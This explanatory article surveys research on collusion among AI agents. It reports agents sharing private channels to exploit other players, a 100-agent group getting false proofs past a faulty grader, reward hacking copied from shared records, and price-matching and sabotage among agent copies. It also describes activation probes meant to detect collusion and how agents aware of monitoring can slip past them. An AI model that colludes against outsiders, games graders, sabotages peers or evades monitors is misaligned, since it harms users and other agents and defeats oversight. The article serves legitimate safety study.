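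Four small open-weight models then played with the tools. In Liar's Bar, allied players with a private channel challenged 30.7% of the time, down from 97.6% without it, and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game. About 80% of their messages shared the cards in their hands, and 74% included a promise not to challenge. These would be good habits in a partnership game, but here they hurt the other two players. The equality of rewards fell from 0.74 to 0.60 in Liar's Bar and from 0.94 to 0.67 in Cleanup, where the outsiders' scores largely stopped rising while the allies kept earning.

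The private channel gives better evidence than the hints, because allies in Liar's Bar received hints not to challenge each other, whereas agents with a channel wrote their own agreements. But the models that played were small and weak, and their accepting an offer does not show how well a stronger model would use it.

### Detecting collusion from internal activity

If agents can collude without revealing it in their messages, a monitor could look inside the models instead. Rose and colleagues did this with probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations (the numbers its network computes as it processes text) as input. They trained the probes on committee discussions in which they had told some agents to collude. The probes scored each agent, and a further rule combined the scores into a verdict on the group.

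Combining the agents' scores is difficult because nobody knows in advance which agents are colluding. Ten agents can form 1,013 groups of two or more. If two of the ten score 0.9 and the rest score 0.1, the highest score is alarming but the average is only 0.26. If all ten score 0.5, the average may be more informative. Rose and colleagues found that no way of combining the scores worked best in every task.

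They then applied the probes, without further training, to blackjack games in which colluding agents counted cards and signalled through their public play. On each of four open-weight models, the best rule achieved an AUROC between 0.99 and 1.00. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen collusive game receives a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, and guessing would give 0.5. Language models that read the transcripts could not tell the games apart without examples of collusion. With examples of the kind used to train the probes, Claude Sonnet caught 11 of 20 collusive games.

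These results are impressive, but they come from the best rule for each model, and anyone using a monitor in practice would have to choose the rule beforehand. A high AUROC also does not determine how many false alarms there will be. Suppose 10 in 1,000 games are collusive, and a detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 5% of honest games. It will flag 9 or 10 collusive games and about 50 honest ones.

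The probes worked less well on collusion that nobody had requested. In one such environment, the agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. A monitor of internal activity would be most useful there, but the probes transferred only partially. They may detect the effects of an instruction to collude as well as collusion itself. Rose and colleagues also cite later work on agents that knew about the monitoring. The probes still ranked those agents fairly well, but with a fixed alarm threshold they could miss much more of the collusion. The method also requires access to every model's activations, which the operator of a mixed team may not have.

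### Cheating and warnings in large groups

Google DeepMind saw both harmful and helpful coordination in one group of 100 agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the agents had to prove 71 mathematical statements and could exchange messages, post on a public board and study accepted proofs in a shared library. They were told not to cheat. Each problem went permanently to the first agent whose proof the automatic grader accepted.

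The agents had solved 37 problems when one of them found a flaw in the grader. Within 27 minutes, the group had false proofs accepted for the other 34. About 9% of the agents cheated readily, and another 5% cheated after first refusing. Another 24% objected or raised the alarm, and 62% never noticed. Some of the agents that changed their minds had seen others cheat without consequences and decided that the threat of punishment was a bluff.

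Nobody had asked the agents to report cheating, but they checked suspicious proofs, warned others and called for the organisers to cancel the cheaters' credit. According to Kumari (2026), in *Can AI agents police each other?*, some also proposed better ways to check proofs. But they could not remove a false proof, block another agent or reopen a problem, and nobody was reading their complaints during the run. Cheating had spread through messages and the shared library, but agents also used these to discover it and warn one another, so cutting off communication would also have removed a safeguard.

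The cheaters may not have been colluding. They competed with one another for problems, and many could learn the trick from the library without any agreement. But their behaviour fits Foxabbott and colleagues' weak definition, because they gained while honest agents lost. The definition could also cover the agents that objected, because honest agents would have gained at the cheaters' expense if the organisers had cancelled the false proofs and reopened the problems. To avoid calling that collusion, one has to measure gains and losses against what the agents would have earned under honest grading, rather than against what the cheaters had already taken.

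In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran controlled experiments on how cheating spreads among agents. Agents solved programming problems that each included one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking the rules. GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time alone. In a team, it cheated 4% of the time if the team's shared record contained only honest work, and 94% of the time if the record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat.

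Agents might copy an example of cheating because they take it as permission, or because it shows them a method that works. Vaid found evidence for both. When a note said that an audit had reversed the example's acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so official approval mattered. But most agents still copied the method even though the note condemned it. Neither explanation requires the agents to agree on anything or to want to help one another.

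An honest agent's warning was much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. After the warning, 82% of agents cheated in that case, compared with 20% when the record had no label on the cheat. This could help explain why the warnings in DeepMind's group did so little, since the grader had already accepted the false proofs. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

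The effect was weaker in networks of 256 agents, where nothing was labelled and each agent saw the work of six neighbours. After Vaid planted one cheater, the share of agents cheating on the first problem grew from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the final share was only 12%. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so cheating did not always carry over from one problem to another.

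### Coordination, coincidence and compromise

Agents can also act alike without influencing one another. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 copies of one model started work on a computer game at the same moment, and 18 of them chose the same name for their copy of the code. An observer who saw only the result might think the agents had agreed on it. Similar agents can fail together too. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where they could talk, all the agents settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time.

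Anthropic also ran a pricing game with three to eight sellers that had equal costs. When the sellers had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. When they could not communicate directly, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public list, which Anthropic also describes as collusion. But matching prices alone would not establish collusion, because competing sellers with equal costs should also end up at the same price. As with the Q-learning sellers, it would help to force one seller to cut its price and see how the others respond.

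Silence is just as easy to misread, because an agent that keeps a decisive fact to itself may be hiding it or just going along with the group. Anthropic gave groups of four agents shared facts that favoured the wrong choice, and gave individual agents decisive facts that the others didn't have. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

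The hardest case to classify began as a conflict. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. Agents running older models usually fought until one locked out the others, or never resolved the conflict, but Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of 120 episodes.

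In several of those episodes, the agents agreed to a speed contest, and the losers gave up the program. The agent working in the language Rust had looked for measures that would seem neutral while favouring Rust, so the agreement was less cooperative than it looked. The losers also gave up what their users had asked for, and those users had no part in the agreement. The three requests were incompatible, so at least two users had to be disappointed, and their losses alone do not prove exploitation. Some other groups stopped fighting and asked a human to decide, which gave the people concerned a say.

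### Whether outcomes settle the question

Foxabbott and colleagues judge collusion by who gains and who loses, not by secrecy or intent. This helps in practice because rewards are much easier to observe than intentions. People can also read too much into agents' behaviour. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) raises the possibility that apparent loyalty between agents is statistical mimicry of human social behaviour.

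Outcomes can show that someone has been harmed, but they are a poor guide to what will happen next. In Zeng and Rudzicz's standard test, GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of secret hints, yet only 3% of the alliances it proposed took effect, because it nearly always invited Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused. Judged by results, GPT-4.1 was almost harmless, but it would not have been with a more willing partner.

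The agents' own gains and losses also can't show whether a team is cooperating or jointly exploiting others, because agents may make sacrifices for a group that harms outsiders. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an account by researchers from METR and Redwood Research, reports that some agents in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

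The choice of remedy also depends on the cause. Suppose three teams each have a regret of 4, and the same outsiders lose in each case. Agents in the first team misunderstood the task, agents in the second copied a bad example from a shared record, and two agents in the third made a private deal. Clearer instructions should help the first team, and a clean record should help the second. The third may need different rewards or an end to the private channel.

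The best approach is to use outcomes to decide whether there is a problem, and the mechanism behind the behaviour to predict whether it will recur and decide how to stop it. An experimenter can find out what the behaviour depends on by changing one thing at a time, without a theory of what the language model intends.

### Tests that separate the explanations

| Test | What it shows | What could fool it |
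|---|---|---|
| Swap partners: replace one agent with a held-out partner | Whether the gain depends on an understanding between particular agents | A new partner may share the same habits, and an honest team can also lose a useful convention |
| Force a deviation: make one agent break the pattern | Whether the others punish it, ignore it or help it recover | Correcting a mistake can look like punishment, and testing only one agent can miss a one-sided arrangement |
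| Count outsiders' losses | Whether anyone pays for the group's gain | An unfair starting point, or victims whom nobody counts, such as users |
| Measure regret | How far the team fell short of its best result, and who bore the loss | Incompetence raises regret, and a careful coalition can keep the team's total high |
| Change the incentive: remove the gain from favouring the group | Whether the behaviour depends on the reward | An agent may follow a habit or the wording of the prompt, or fail to notice the change |
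| Inspect internal states | Whether agents resemble known colluders even when their messages look innocent | Probes trained on requested collusion may miss other kinds, and false alarms can outnumber real cases |

The tests work best in combination. Suppose two agents in a ticket-sharing team keep getting the light work. If their teammates are better at the heavy work and the team's regret is low, this may be a sensible division of labour. If regret is high and the teammates lose, the next step is to replace one of the pair with a different model. If the pattern disappears, it depended on that particular pair. A fresh run of the original pair with no reward for light work would then show whether they were pursuing that reward. If they still choose the light work without the reward, habit is a more likely explanation than an agreement between them.

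Any test of behaviour can give misleading results if the agents recognise it as a test. One agent in DeepMind's study guessed that the organisers had planted problems to see whether agents would cheat. An agent that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would, so the strongest evidence comes from how agents respond to changes that look like ordinary events, such as a teammate dropping out or a price changing.
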